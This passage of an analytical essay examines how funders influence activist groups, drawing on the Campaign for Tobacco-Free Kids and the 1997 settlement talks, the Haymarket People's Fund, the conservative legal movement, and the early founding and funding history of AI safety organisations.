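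On the scale of founding, the campaign is a funder-conceived group. But part of its start-up money came from inside the movement, because its second funder, the cancer society, had been fighting smoking for decades.

### The sums and the rule on lobbying

Published figures for the Campaign's funding differ because they cover different donors and years.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $30 million | Announced in February 1996 for five years: at least $20 million from the foundation and up to $10 million from the cancer society |
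| $33 million | The same pledges plus smaller ones from other donors, by October 1996 |
| $50 million | The foundation's renewal in 1999, for five years |
| $14 million | The foundation's last grant, announced in October 2004, for three years |
| $84 million | The foundation's three grants together ($20 million, $50 million and $14 million) |

The first row comes from Lawton's *Center To Target Tobacco Use by Youths* (1996) and the second from Marchetti. Philanthropy Roundtable gives the total of $84 million over eleven years. Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report* (2013), a draft review of the foundation's tobacco work, puts the total at $95 million, but the three grants it lists add up to $84 million.

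From 1999 the foundation supplied about $10 million of the Campaign's annual budget of about $15 million. The Campaign's executive director, William Corr, admitted in 2005 that because of this support the group had never built much of a fund-raising department. The last grant came to less than $5 million a year, and the Campaign began looking for other donors.

Corr also said the foundation's money paid for every major part of the work except lobbying. The Campaign had planned from the start to lobby in Washington and the states, so it had to find other money for that. Such a rule constrains a group less than it may seem to. If $10 million of a $15 million budget cannot go to lobbying, the group can spend that $10 million on research and publicity and pay its lobbyists from the other $5 million, within the legal limits for charities. The foundation's state coalitions likewise had to raise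 matching funds for lobbying. The Campaign later had a sister organization, the Tobacco-Free Kids Action Fund, whose tax status allowed more lobbying.

Foundations could go further than this when they wanted to. In 1994 the California Wellness Foundation spent $4 million on publicity about a state ballot measure, backed by tobacco companies, that would have repealed local smoking laws. The material was legal because it presented both sides, and it told voters who was on each side. Voters rejected the measure.

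### The talks of 1997

Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in 1994 to recover what it had spent treating smokers, and by the end of 1997 forty-one states had sued. Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998) describe what followed in detail, though as participants. Bloch helped run the coalition against the deal, and Daynard had represented plaintiffs against the industry. When news of secret settlement talks came out in the summer of 1996, anti-smoking groups united in condemning them. The parties then resumed the talks, again in secret, and this time Myers, who had become the Campaign's executive vice president, took part.

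Myers has said that the state attorneys general and the White House asked him to join the talks because he knew the industry and the views of public health experts. According to a PBS profile, the attorneys general first met an industry emissary at Myers's office in March 1997. Shatenstein's *Smoke in their eyes* recounts that Myers met the heads of Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds at a Virginia hotel on April 3. Once the talks became public, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids said that it had consulted the leaders of the main health charities and medical associations, and that any proposal would have to go before the public health community, Congress and the public.

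The parties announced a deal on June 20, 1997. The companies would pay about $360 billion, accept restrictions on advertising and some FDA regulation, and pay penalties if youth smoking did not fall by set amounts. In return, Congress would pass a law protecting them from many kinds of lawsuit. Myers and Novelli spoke at the announcement, and the Campaign urged Congress to support the package.

The case for the deal was that lawsuits had achieved very little, with the industry losing one case in nearly forty years. Falling share prices had now made the companies willing to bargain, and they were offering some things that no court could order. California Healthline's *SETTLEMENT* quotes Meyer Koplow, an industry lawyer, who argued that the companies would never voluntarily restrict their advertising without protection from lawsuits.

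Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine in San Francisco who had published leaked industry documents and campaigned for California's smoking laws, thought the opposite. He believed the documents had changed the odds in court, and that it was foolish to settle before the lawyers had finished finding out what the companies had done. In CorpWatch's *Dr. Stan Glantz on The Tobacco Settlement*, he said the good parts of the deal could be won in state courts and only the bad parts needed Congress. A company safe from lawsuits at home would also have the money to expand abroad. When Mississippi settled alone in July for about $3 billion, without giving the industry immunity, Glantz calculated that a national deal on the same terms would be worth $3 trillion. That calculation is unfair because it compares Mississippi's Medicaid costs with the whole country's medical bill, but his argument about immunity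 doesn't depend on it.

C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, who had just left the FDA, were willing to work through Congress but wanted a much stronger law. Members of Congress asked them to lead an advisory committee, which judged in July that the deal fell far short of sound policy. By February 1998 they opposed giving the industry any concessions. Koop declined to be a spokesman for the Campaign's side, saying he couldn't understand why its members were not holding "the carrot out further in front of the horse".

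Local activists had the more practical fear that a federal bargain, negotiated without them, could undo what they had been winning in city councils and state legislatures. By 1992, according to Bridgespan, more than 500 municipalities had adopted ordinances to protect nonsmokers, with much of the pressure coming from groups funded by ordinary citizens. The activists knew from experience that industry lobbyists liked to use complicated bills to hide clauses that stopped states and towns from passing stricter laws.

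The quarrel became personal. Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001) describes picketers outside the Campaign's office handing out "WANTED" fliers with pictures of Myers and Novelli. They suggested that the group expected to make millions from administering the settlement money. The charge was false, but it persisted even after the group promised to take none of the money.

### How the legislation failed

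By the fall of 1997 there were two coalitions. The Campaign organized ENACT, which included the cancer society, the American Heart Association and the American Medical Association. For months ENACT avoided taking a position on immunity. Early in 1998 it promised to judge any bill by its overall effect on public health, which opponents took to mean that it would accept some protection for the industry. The other coalition, Save Lives, Not Tobacco, opposed any protection. It grew to more than 350 organizations, mostly state and local, on a tiny budget. The American Lung Association was the only large national health charity to oppose legal protection without qualification.

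Senator John McCain's bill reached the Senate floor in May 1998. It raised the cigarette tax by $1.10 a pack and strengthened the health measures in the deal, but gave the companies less than they had bargained for. Its main concession to them was a cap of $6.5 billion a year on damages payments. The companies withdrew their support and spent $40 million on advertisements calling it a tax-and-spend bill. The Senate voted not to kill an amendment that would remove the legal protections. Some senators who voted this way opposed immunity, and others hoped the amendment would sink the bill. The Senate also diverted much of the revenue to a tax cut for married couples. In June the bill's supporters fell short of the 60 votes they needed to end debate, and the Republican leadership withdrew it.

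Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission who trained activists, wrote a book defending his friend Myers. He concluded that the movement's own leaders struck what Publishers Weekly called the "killing blows". He thought Glantz and his allies had made compromise shameful at the one moment when it would have been worthwhile. Pertschuk also admitted that Myers had made mistakes, leaving important allies uninformed and so letting Glantz tell the story first. Shatenstein, reviewing the book, thought Pertschuk was much too gentle on Myers. He blamed the damage on Myers's decision to go to the Virginia meeting alone and in secret, and noted that Pertschuk had interviewed nearly all the principal players except Glantz.

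Bloch and her colleagues instead blamed the industry's money and Congress, and counted the movement's divisions as a lesser factor. Their account seems closer to the truth. The companies could walk away whenever a bill demanded too much of them, and a united movement asking for a strong bill would have demanded more. For Pertschuk to be right, the movement would have had to unite behind a bill weak enough for the companies to accept, and Koop and Kessler would probably not have supported one.

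Each side turned out to be partly right. Four states settled separately for about $36 billion, and in November 1998 the remaining 46 settled for $206 billion. The total was about two-thirds of the sum in the 1997 deal, and the states got it without Congress granting the industry immunity, though they gave up their own claims. So Glantz was mostly right about the money. But the November agreement gave the FDA no authority and set no penalties for failing to reduce youth smoking. Congress did not give the FDA that authority until 2009, in a law on which the Campaign was a prominent adviser.

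### Patron, Washington or judgment

The group's willingness to negotiate looks like what the channeling thesis predicts. A foundation created a professional organization, and within about a year its leaders were bargaining with the industry they were supposed to fight. But the foundation, the Washington setting and the leaders' own opinions could each explain their willingness to negotiate.

There is little sign of pressure from the foundation. Glantz, who had every reason to look for it, named the foundation as one of the Campaign's creators and still put the blame on Myers, who in his words "wanted a deal". He thought the industry had picked Myers for that reason. The cancer society and the heart association took the same side, although both raise their money from the public. They were also the Campaign's patrons, and in Glantz's telling Myers had talked their leaders round by bringing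 them into the secret, so the influence ran from the grantee to the funders. Lonnie Bristow, a past president of the American Medical Association, later joined the talks too, and his organization has members who pay dues. (It was not wholly separate from the foundation, since it housed the national office of SmokeLess States.)

Experience in Washington explains more of the split. Bloch and her colleagues found that it ran largely between national leaders and state and local advocates, sometimes within the same organization. The grassroots governing body of the American Medical Association voted against special legal protections while its national leadership worked with ENACT. People who deal with Congress every week get used to bills in which every powerful interest receives something. But the lung association opposed the deal after years in the same Washington coalition as Myers, and Koop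 and Kessler, who also opposed it, knew Washington well.

Location probably mattered most because it gave Myers the opportunity to join the talks. Officials who wanted a deal knew to call him. PBS attributes his place there to his acquaintance with Al Gore, by then vice president, whose support he had enlisted when he worked on warning labels at the Federal Trade Commission. A paper in the files of Clinton's Domestic Policy Council describes the ENACT groups as "generally more moderate" than Koop and Kessler.

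The evidence for Myers's own judgment is the strongest, because it begins before the foundation took any interest in tobacco. In the 1980s he helped win partial measures from Congress, such as stronger warning labels and a ban on smoking on airlines. In 2005 he testified that he had never wanted to put the tobacco companies out of business, because that would not help the 45 to 50 million Americans already addicted. He had reason to sound reasonable in front of a judge, but his record fits his testimony. He also behaved the same way again. In October 2004 the newspaper Roll Call, as quoted in SourceWatch's *The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids*, reported that the Campaign had been meeting secretly with Philip Morris over legislation then before Congress, without telling its closest allies. By then Myers was the group's president, and the foundation was reducing its support.

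The foundation still influenced the campaign by choosing whom to fund. It turned down the doctors who said "Barfboro" and helped to build an organization that hired a pragmatic marketing executive and a lawyer with fifteen years' experience of legislative compromise, so it did not need to tell them to be moderate. Myers might well have been in the talks without the foundation, since he was the health charities' longtime lawyer and knew Gore, but he would not have had an $11 million organization with which to assemble ENACT and advertise for a bill.

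The older groups are an imperfect comparison, partly because the foundation was trying to supply what they lacked. Doctors Ought to Care was more disruptive than the Campaign, but Action on Smoking and Health was not much more so. It worked from Washington through lawyers, regulators and Congress, with money from individual donors. The Campaign differed most clearly from the activists who lived on small gifts in that it had the staff and standing to bargain for the whole movement, and it used them. It did not silence the others, who organized a larger coalition against it within months.

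The state coalitions that the foundation also funded, through SmokeLess States, would make a better comparison, because they had the same patron as the Campaign but were far from Washington. If most of them sided with Save Lives, the patron's money can't have been what made groups willing to settle. Bloch and her colleagues describe the opposition as mainly state and local but do not sort it by funder.

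### What the evaluators would not attribute

In 2009, as it wound down its tobacco work, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation hired the Center for Public Program Evaluation to assess nearly $700 million of spending since 1991. The evaluators interviewed more than 50 staff members, grantees and collaborators and analyzed data on smoking and deaths. According to the foundation, they found it impossible to "attribute or allocate a fair share" of the results to it or to any other leading funder or advocate, so they examined what all of them had achieved together.

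An earlier evaluation, described in Harvard Family Research Project (2007), dealt with the Campaign alone. For the foundation, the Lewin Group, a consulting firm, interviewed almost 70 officials, journalists, researchers and advocates, including some of the Campaign's critics. Interviews like these can show a group's reputation and where its relationships are weak, but not what would have happened without it.

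The retrospective's best-known numbers come from a companion report by the economist Frank Chaloupka, whose research the foundation had also funded. Chaloupka (2011), in *IMPACT*, estimated that higher cigarette prices and smoke-free laws between 1993 and 2010 left the country with about 5.3 million fewer smokers and prevented about 60,000 deaths. These are estimates of what the policies did, regardless of who secured them. Higher taxes and the price increases that followed the 1998 state settlement accounted for about 3.7 million of the 5.3 million. That settlement was reached after the bill the Campaign had backed failed.

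Smoking had also been falling since the 1960s, and the federal government turned against the industry at about the same time as the foundation did. Open Philanthropy's reviewer concluded that the movement's effect was well documented but the foundation's own contribution was not. Chaloupka's totals were probably too low because, as he noted, they left out local smoking ordinances, the kind of law that the older nonsmokers' rights groups had been winning before the Campaign existed.

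## What changes when funders and activists share people and beliefs

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation never had to persuade Matthew Myers to compromise, because he already believed in it. In some causes, nearly every grant goes to people who already agree with the funder. The donors and activists went to the same colleges, read the same books and hire each other's staff, so funders rarely meet an applicant whose plans surprise them. Channeling is then hard to detect, and it may not be happening at all.

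### Shared people and shared worldviews

Funders and activists share people when staff move between a foundation and the groups it funds, when somebody sits on both boards, when activists judge grant applications, or when people on the two sides are friends. They share a worldview when they explain the problem in the same way and agree on what works against it.

The young heirs who started the Vanguard Foundation in San Francisco in the early 1970s met every two weeks to choose grants and socialized in the weeks between. They were friends, but their politics ranged from the left wing of the Democratic Party to none at all. Teresa Odendahl studied them for a 1990 book, and her chapter on them appears in Organize the Rich's *The Alternative Fund Movement*.

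Funders and activists can also agree without meeting. George Pillsbury, an heir to the flour company, wanted to support the Black Panthers' community work in New Haven anonymously while he was a student at Yale. *Change Not Charity* (Lurie, 2016) recounts that he left a paper bag with $200 in cash outside their door, though he later went in and volunteered. Professional advisers can keep the two sides apart permanently. *Your Inner Philanthropist* (Ostrander, 2006) describes the head of an advisory firm who sometimes walked back and forth between a room of donors and a room of recipients to see whether their goals matched. He told Susan Ostrander, a sociologist, that donors would be uncomfortable in the same room as recipients.

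When funders and activists share people, the main effects are that each side understands the other better and has more to lose from a quarrel. A director who once worked at the foundation knows which proposals it will approve, and a program officer who once ran campaigns can tell a real campaign from a well-written proposal. Friendships also make funders reluctant to cut off a group that has stopped achieving much. Shared beliefs change what the two sides want. A funder who agrees with a group's tactics has no reason to press for different ones.

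A group that values its independence should therefore worry most about a funder who is close to it but disagrees with it. Ostrander's example is venture philanthropy, in which donors treat grants as investments. They recruit members for a grantee's board, join it themselves, hire its executives and coach its managers, so they see what they dislike and can change it. Having a friend on the funder's side doesn't always help. James Weldon Johnson, who ran the NAACP in the 1920s, was also a director of the Garland Fund, but in Francis's account the fund's money still drew the NAACP away from its campaign against racial violence.

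### A hundred founders on a scale

Suppose a hundred people each want to start a group on the same issue. Their preferred tactics range evenly from 0 (quiet advice to officials) to 1 (disruptive protest), so their average is 0.5. The only funder prefers 0.3, perhaps lobbying with some publicity.

If the funder works by pressure, it funds all hundred groups and moves each one halfway from the level of disruption its founder wanted to 0.3. The quietest group goes from 0 to 0.15, the most disruptive goes from 1 to 0.65, and the average ends at 0.4.

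If the funder works by selection, it doesn't change any of the groups. All hundred apply, and it funds the forty whose tactics lie between 0.1 and 0.5. It rejects fifty for being too disruptive and ten for being too quiet. The average funded group is at 0.3.

Now suppose the funder belongs to a community that already thinks only tactics between 0.1 and 0.5 work. Only the forty founders in that range belong to it, and only they apply. The funder pays them all without refusing anyone or asking anyone to change, and the average is again 0.3.

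An outsider can recognize pressure from the list of grants, because the list includes a hundred groups, some of them beyond 0.5. Selection and the shared community both produce a list of the same forty groups, with the same tactics and money, so the outsider would need the file of rejected applications to tell them apart. A funder in the shared community can honestly say that it has never pressured anyone or turned anyone away, but sixty founders still have no money, as they would under selection.

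The two differ if the funder changes its mind. For example, its preference might move from 0.3 to 0.7 while the founders' preferences stay the same.

| | Who applies | Whom the funder pays | Average when it prefers 0.3 | Average when it prefers 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | All 100 | All 100 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Selection | All 100 | The 40 nearest its preference | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Shared community | The 40 between 0.1 and 0.5 | Everyone who applies | 0.3 | 0.3, if it goes on paying everyone |

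A selecting funder drops its old grantees and picks forty new ones between 0.5 and 0.9. This takes only one round of grants, because those founders were applying all along. In the shared community, the same forty people come back with the same plans and beliefs, and the funder now disagrees with them for the first time. It can fund them anyway and leave the average at 0.3, or refuse them all and have nobody to fund. It can also press them to change, and if it moves each one halfway to 0.7, the average rises to 0.5.

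This assumes that the other sixty founders stayed away because they were not part of the community. They may instead have guessed that the funder would refuse them. In that case, they will hear about the funder's change of mind, those between 0.5 and 0.9 will apply, and the average will reach 0.7 a year or two late. This is still selection by the funder, but no refusals are visible because these founders never applied.

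The forty might also change their minds when the funder does, and arrive at 0.7 with new arguments for it. The same evidence may have persuaded everyone. But if this happens every time the funder's view changes, the better explanation is that they were following the funder from the start, whether or not they knew it.

### How closeness might free activists

The Coalition for Human Dignity, a volunteer group in Portland, Oregon, formed after neo-Nazi skinheads murdered an Ethiopian student there in the 1980s. Its members painted over Nazi graffiti and patrolled the rock clubs where the skinheads recruited, and were assaulted for it. Scot Nakagawa, one of its organizers, told Lurie that the group had plenty of local support but that foundations "wouldn't touch us". The McKenzie River Gathering Foundation, a local fund where activists helped choose the grants, gave the coalition $2,000. Its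 grant director also met Nakagawa in a restaurant and taught him how to write a proposal. Other money followed. Nakagawa joined the fund's grant panel and eventually became its executive director.

In this case, the funder and the activists had people in common, which let the funder see past a bad application from a risky group. Someone who knew the Portland scene could judge whether the group was serious, while a stranger at a large foundation would have had only a clumsy proposal, some alarming tactics and no track record to go on.

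Shared beliefs also reduce the need for paperwork. Grant conditions and progress reports partly make up for a lack of trust, so a funder writes more into the contract when it is less confident that a group will do what it wants. A funder who shares the group's outlook can give unrestricted money without supervising how it is spent. Guedes (2025), in *Will the Revolution Be Funded?*, a master's thesis on nine radical European foundations, found that relations between the foundations and their grantees tended to be closer and more honest than usual, though tensions remained. She attributed this to the foundations' standing as "movement insiders", a term she took from Ostrander. However, all fourteen of her interviews were with organizations that had received money, and those that had not might have described the foundations differently.

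Letting activists choose the grants helps only as far as the activists differ among themselves, and the voting rule matters too. If a panel of nine people with preferences spaced evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 chooses by majority vote, a proposal near 0.5 will beat one at either end, because the person in the middle decides close votes. If each member can award one grant alone, the money spreads over the whole scale. A donor who wanted to avoid steering a movement would probably do better with the second rule, though it would fund some proposals that eight of the nine think foolish.

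### How it might trap them

INCITE! could replace the Ford Foundation's money with house parties because its friends were outside Ford's social circle. When funders and activists belong to the same close community, the people who would come to the party know the foundation's program officer, may have a grant from her, and might want her job one day. A dissenter risks her friendships and career as well as her group's budget. Fewer people will listen to her, too, because the trustees, reviewers and rival groups who would normally object share the views of the people she is criticizing.

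Shared judgment also makes errors bigger. Suppose five groups each assess a promising strategy, with a 30 percent chance of getting it wrong. If they judge independently, all five will be wrong about once in 400 times. If they all take their assessment from the same circle, all five will be wrong 30 percent of the time. Having a diversity of funders protects a cause against this only if the funders think independently.

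Lurie's history of the Funding Exchange offers some evidence for these worries. The Funding Exchange was a national network of local funds, including McKenzie River, that wealthy young activists set up in 1979. It closed its national office after 2012. The network's board commissioned the history, and 28 people gave interviews for it, so the criticism comes mostly from people friendly to the network. Jane Kimondo, a former board member, recalled that at the quarterly meetings "all too often people felt intimidated and silenced". Zeke Spier, who ran a separate social justice fund in Seattle, thought potential donors stayed away because they feared saying the wrong thing and being ostracized.

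The network as a whole also seems to have made a mistake in not reconsidering its early belief that small grants to small groups do the most good. This was largely true when nobody else made such grants, but by the mid-1990s larger foundations had entered the same field. "We never went back and said let's look at our assumptions," said David Nicholson, who directed the Minneapolis fund. In 2006 the national office proposed adding outsiders to the board to bring in a broader view, but most members insisted on keeping a seat for every local fund, which left little room for anyone else.

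Shared belief explains only part of this. Lillian Jimenez, another board member, said the network had no single ideology and that people were "all over the place" on what progressive politics meant. Much of the silence came from bitter arguments about race, over how strictly the local funds should meet targets for the makeup of their boards and staff. The members shared an identity and friends, but agreed less than they expected one another to. Dissent may be harder in such a group than in one where everyone agrees, because disagreement is always about to break out and everyone has learned to dread it.

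### The Haymarket People's Fund

Pillsbury moved to Massachusetts after Yale, heard about Vanguard from his mother and started a similar fund, the Haymarket People's Fund, in Boston in July 1974 with other young heirs. Vanguard's donors made the grants themselves at first, later added a board of community activists and then merged the two groups. Haymarket's donors went further, giving up any say over grants and leaving the decisions to activists.

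If funders make movements milder, Haymarket should be an exception. Ostrander spent two years observing the fund for her 1995 book *Money for Change*. On the book's page at Temple University Press, Craig Jenkins, co-author of the 1986 study behind the channeling thesis, writes that the fund had overcome the clash between movements and rich donors by letting activists make the decisions and "making the donors into movement activists". Sarah Engelhardt, then president of the Foundation Center, read the same book as a study of money's enduring power to co-opt. Both were recommending the book, so their comments are weak evidence on whether Haymarket was an exception.

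Haymarket's grants are better evidence. They went to tenants, prisoners, welfare recipients, antiwar groups and others whom most foundations avoided. According to fundsforNGOs, its current criteria favor groups whose "analysis and vision" limit their access to government and corporate money. Among the hundred founders, those criteria would favor the sixty whom the other funder refused.

It is still a preference, and Haymarket has always turned groups away. According to SNAC's archival history, *Haymarket People's Fund*, the fund in its early years would not support service or advocacy projects, food co-ops, alternative schools, groups less than a year old, or groups with budgets above $100,000. The eight regional boards that chose the grants after 1977 had some latitude, and the one in western Massachusetts gave to many groups that provided food and shelter. The budget limit, now $400,000,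 works against the professional organizations that foundations usually favor, but a successful grantee eventually becomes too large to qualify.

Activist control replaced the donors' preferences with those of a panel whose members are not chosen at random. Haymarket People's Fund's *New England Funding Panel Role & Commitment* describes a panel of up to eighteen community organizers who serve three-year terms. Within six months, each must attend a two-and-a-half-day workshop called Undoing Racism. Members help recruit and nominate new members, and the fund's board approves every nomination. They also look for applicants and help them apply. An organizer who thought the workshop a waste of time would be unlikely to volunteer, even though nobody has to pass a test of opinion. The fund was still recruiting for the panel in August 2023, when Maine Philanthropy Center (2023) circulated a call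 for members.

In 1999 Haymarket began to turn itself into an antiracist organization and changed its grant-making to match, a shift that resembles the move from 0.3 to 0.7. Haymarket says in Open Media Boston's *Haymarket People's Fund* that it met "intense resistance" from white activists who believed that racism wasn't an issue in Vermont, Maine or New Hampshire, or that Boston had already dealt with it.

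If the fund had only been selecting applicants who already agreed with it, its change of views would have disappointed some applicants and attracted new ones without causing a quarrel. If the activists had merely been following the money, they would have changed their views when the fund did. The resistance suggests that many people in the community held their opinions for reasons of their own. It also shows that the community had never agreed as fully as it might have seemed to, though nobody had needed to find that out before. The rules for the panel look like a way to restore agreement by choosing people who already agree.

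That reading is uncertain. The account omits how many of the resisters had grants and whether they lost them. The change was also mainly about what organizing should be for, and less about how disruptive it should be. A researcher could compare the grant lists from before and after 1999 to see whether most of the same groups stayed and changed their programs to follow the fund, or whether the fund replaced them with groups that shared its views. Ford Foundation's *Haymarket People's Fund* records a $27,060 grant in November 2019 to measure how the process influenced grantees' antiracist organizing. That evaluation is a poor source for this question because the money went to Haymarket itself, and a grantee hoping for another grant has reason to report a good influence.

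Donors have always been able to give their money elsewhere. Odendahl noted that funds that shut donors out of decisions did not attract many wealthy contributors unless they offered something else, such as the company of other heirs with similar doubts about their money. Lurie reports that funds using the pure activist model eventually alienated a significant number of donors. Pillsbury himself came to think that the mistake was "taking it too far and making it an absolute".

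Haymarket's money now comes partly from other institutions. Grantable's *Haymarket People's Fund Inc*, which uses tax filings, counts $6.0 million from 39 funders between 2020 and 2025, including $1.3 million from the Common Counsel Foundation. In the same years Haymarket gave away about $6.9 million, according to the yearly figures in OpenGrants' *Grants paid by Haymarket People's Fund Inc* (2026). The panel is free to choose among groups, but those institutions chose to give through the panel, and they could stop. Their choice matters even if it isn't political. A foundation that gives Haymarket $200,000 because it likes the idea of activists deciding has no view about any particular tenants' union, so its grant may involve about as little channeling as institutional money can.

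In 2025 Haymarket made 122 grants that averaged under $15,000, and Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Who Decides* describes grant-making with community participation as a small part of the total. If radical groups in New England depend on a few such funds, the preferences of eighteen people there carry more weight than they would in a region with more choices.

### The funders of the conservative legal movement

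The Haymarket donors gave up control to people whose politics they mostly admired. The American foundations that built the conservative legal movement kept control of their money but used that control lightly. The political scientist Steven Teles explains why in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008).

The conservative legal movement began badly. In the 1970s businessmen set up conservative public interest law firms around the country to counter Ralph Nader's lawyers. One was the Mountain States Legal Foundation in Denver, whose backers included Joseph Coors. Executives sat on the firms' boards and business supplied much of their money. The lawyers tended to believe in free markets, so they disagreed with the companies whenever a company wanted to protect its profits with a subsidy or a license that kept competitors out. In a 1980 report commissioned by the Scaife Foundation,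 the lawyer Michael Horowitz wrote that the firms were too close to business to claim that they served the public, and that they were failing to attract the best young lawyers.

Later organizations had patrons who cared more about ideas. Law students at Yale and Chicago started the Federalist Society in 1982, with Robert Bork and Antonin Scalia as faculty advisers and early money from the Institute for Educational Affairs, a conservative grant-maker. The John M. Olin Foundation put tens of millions of dollars into law and economics, a school of thought that judges laws by their effects on incentives and efficiency. Clint Bolick and Chip Mellor, who had both worked at Mountain States, opened the Institute for Justice in 1991 with seed money from Charles Koch. The circle of funders was small, and Michael Joyce ran three of them in turn: the Institute for Educational Affairs, Olin, and the Bradley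 Foundation, another large conservative donor.

Teles describes patrons who gave for the long term, accepted results that were hard to measure and mostly left their grantees alone. They could do this because they knew the grantees and trusted their convictions. The regional firms also had close ties to their funders, through their boards, but those ties made the firms timid. This suggests that shared beliefs protect a group and close ties alone do not. The comparison isn't clean, because the later founders had watched the earlier firms fail and knew what to avoid.

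Sharing beliefs with its funders did not make the conservative legal movement's goals milder. Business donors had wanted relief from particular regulations, while the lawyers and foundation officers of the 1980s hoped to change how judges read the Constitution. From the start, the movement used conventional tactics such as conferences, scholarship and lawsuits. Funders probably did not channel it toward these tactics, since law students who want to be judges seldom favor disruptive protest. The Federalist Society's founders also chose to sponsor debates and take no official positions, which let libertarians and traditional conservatives stay in the same organization.

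The funders did not demand complete agreement. Olin paid for law and economics at Harvard and other leading schools under scholars who were not all conservatives. It valued the schools' prestige and expected the subject to have a conservative influence anyway.

The same record is partial evidence against the fear that a close community will never notice its mistakes. Horowitz, a conservative, criticized conservative firms with a conservative foundation's money. Teles warns against the "myth of diabolical competence", the belief of many liberals that the right had worked from a master plan. The funders made plenty of errors and learned from some of them. But they had an advantage that many causes lack. A law firm loses cases in public and can count its defeats every year, so its friends cannot go on for long agreeing that all is well. It is much harder for a community to find out that it is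 wrong when results take decades to show or nobody can tell what caused them.

It also matters that Teles studied a successful case. Another group of like-minded donors and activists may have trusted one another just as much, backed the wrong idea for twenty years and left no archive.

Bolick and Mellor are close to a real example of the hundred founders. They held their views through the 1980s, when the regional firms' business backers did not want the kind of lawsuits the two had in mind. They were ready when Koch, a donor with different preferences, appeared. The Institute for Justice was founded in 1991 because Koch funded it, but the funding did not need to change what its founders thought.

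### Telling shared belief from selection

Because the grants look the same, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. These observations would help to separate the two.

| What to look at | If the funder selects | If the community shares a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applications, and inquiries the funder discouraged | Many, often from groups with other tactics | Few, mostly for weak plans |
| Would-be founders who never applied | They expected a refusal | They did not know the fund, or did not want what it offered |
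| Members who pay for their own work | They use a wide range of tactics | They use the same tactics as the grantees |
| The funder's preference moves | New groups replace old ones within a few rounds | The same people argue, resist or leave |
| A funder with other tastes arrives | Groups with other tactics appear quickly | Few people in the community take the money |

Would-be founders who never applied are the most useful of these and the hardest to find. They don't appear in a foundation's files, because people who expect a refusal don't write to it. A researcher would have to start with a list the funder did not make, such as everyone who spoke at public meetings on the issue or wrote about it, and ask each person whether they considered applying and what they expected to happen.

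Retired professors, volunteers and heirs do not depend on funders for their income, so their motives are easier to identify. If they belong to the same community as salaried staff and choose the same methods, money is a poor explanation for that choice. They may still care what their friends think, so the comparison cannot separate belief from the wish to belong.

Interviews aren't enough to detect deference, because a grantee who sincerely agrees with a funder and one who has learned to agree will give the same answer. Researchers can start with what grantees wrote before they met the funder, as with Myers. They can also talk to former grantees. If people tend to start objecting soon after they take a job elsewhere, they probably had the objections before. Another test is to compare answers to a survey that guarantees anonymity with what the same people say under their own names. The gap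 is a rough measure of how risky they think it is to disagree openly.

Even a belief that passes these tests may have been shaped by earlier funding. The students who started the Federalist Society held their opinions before any foundation funded them, but students who joined ten years later heard many of the arguments for the first time at lectures that foundations had paid for. By the time they were lawyers applying for grants, nobody needed to select them for their views or press them to change. To find out how much of their agreement the funders had produced, a researcher would need to know what they thought before their first lecture and compare them with classmates who never went.

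## Who founded the AI safety organizations

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, either through misuse or because people lose control of it. The field's largest donor, Coefficient Giving (2025), says that it "jumpstarted the field" beginning in 2015, but the oldest organization was already fifteen years old by then. The donors can seem to have set up the whole field because they and its staff often come from the same circles.

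### Before the large donors

In February 2000 the SL4 mailing list opened for discussing superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first email to February 6. On July 27 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught twenty-year-old who had been posting essays on such lists, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

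The Atkinses also paid for the institute's early work. On Jack Walker's questionnaire, this would have counted as start-up aid from individuals, although the donors were also founders. The institute's goal at the time was to make superhuman AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky concluded only later that such an AI would be very dangerous unless people first solved some hard problems, and the institute then turned to those problems.

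Others came to similar worries through academic philosophy. Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, inside a new school funded by the technology writer James Martin. Yudkowsky opened the discussion site LessWrong in 2009, and it became the main meeting place for people who took the danger seriously.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, formed separately. In 2009 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Another Oxford group started 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, in 2011. The people behind both groups chose the name "effective altruism" around then. Many of them knew Bostrom or read LessWrong, and concern about AI spread among them before there were many grants for work on it.

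GiveWell had independent founders as well. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld worked at a hedge fund and wanted to give to charity without spending all their spare time on research. According to Open Philanthropy, they set out to help people in the same position by finding charities with strong evidence of success. GiveWell published its first business plan in April 2007. AI safety had no evidence of that kind, so it was not an obvious cause for them.

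### One funder with four names

Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist, set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give that fortune away in their lifetimes. They went to GiveWell for advice. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, this led to GiveWell Labs, a joint project that could consider any cause anywhere, while GiveWell kept to proven charities. GiveWell Labs began looking into global catastrophic risks in 2013. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in June 2017, dropped "Project" from its name in 2019 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

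Accounts differ even on who founded Coefficient Giving. Smith (2026), in the Semafor interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, credits Moskovitz and Tuna with launching it, while GiveWell says it was "incubated at GiveWell". Both accounts are reasonable, because the couple supplied the money and the people they had asked for advice supplied the method and the staff.

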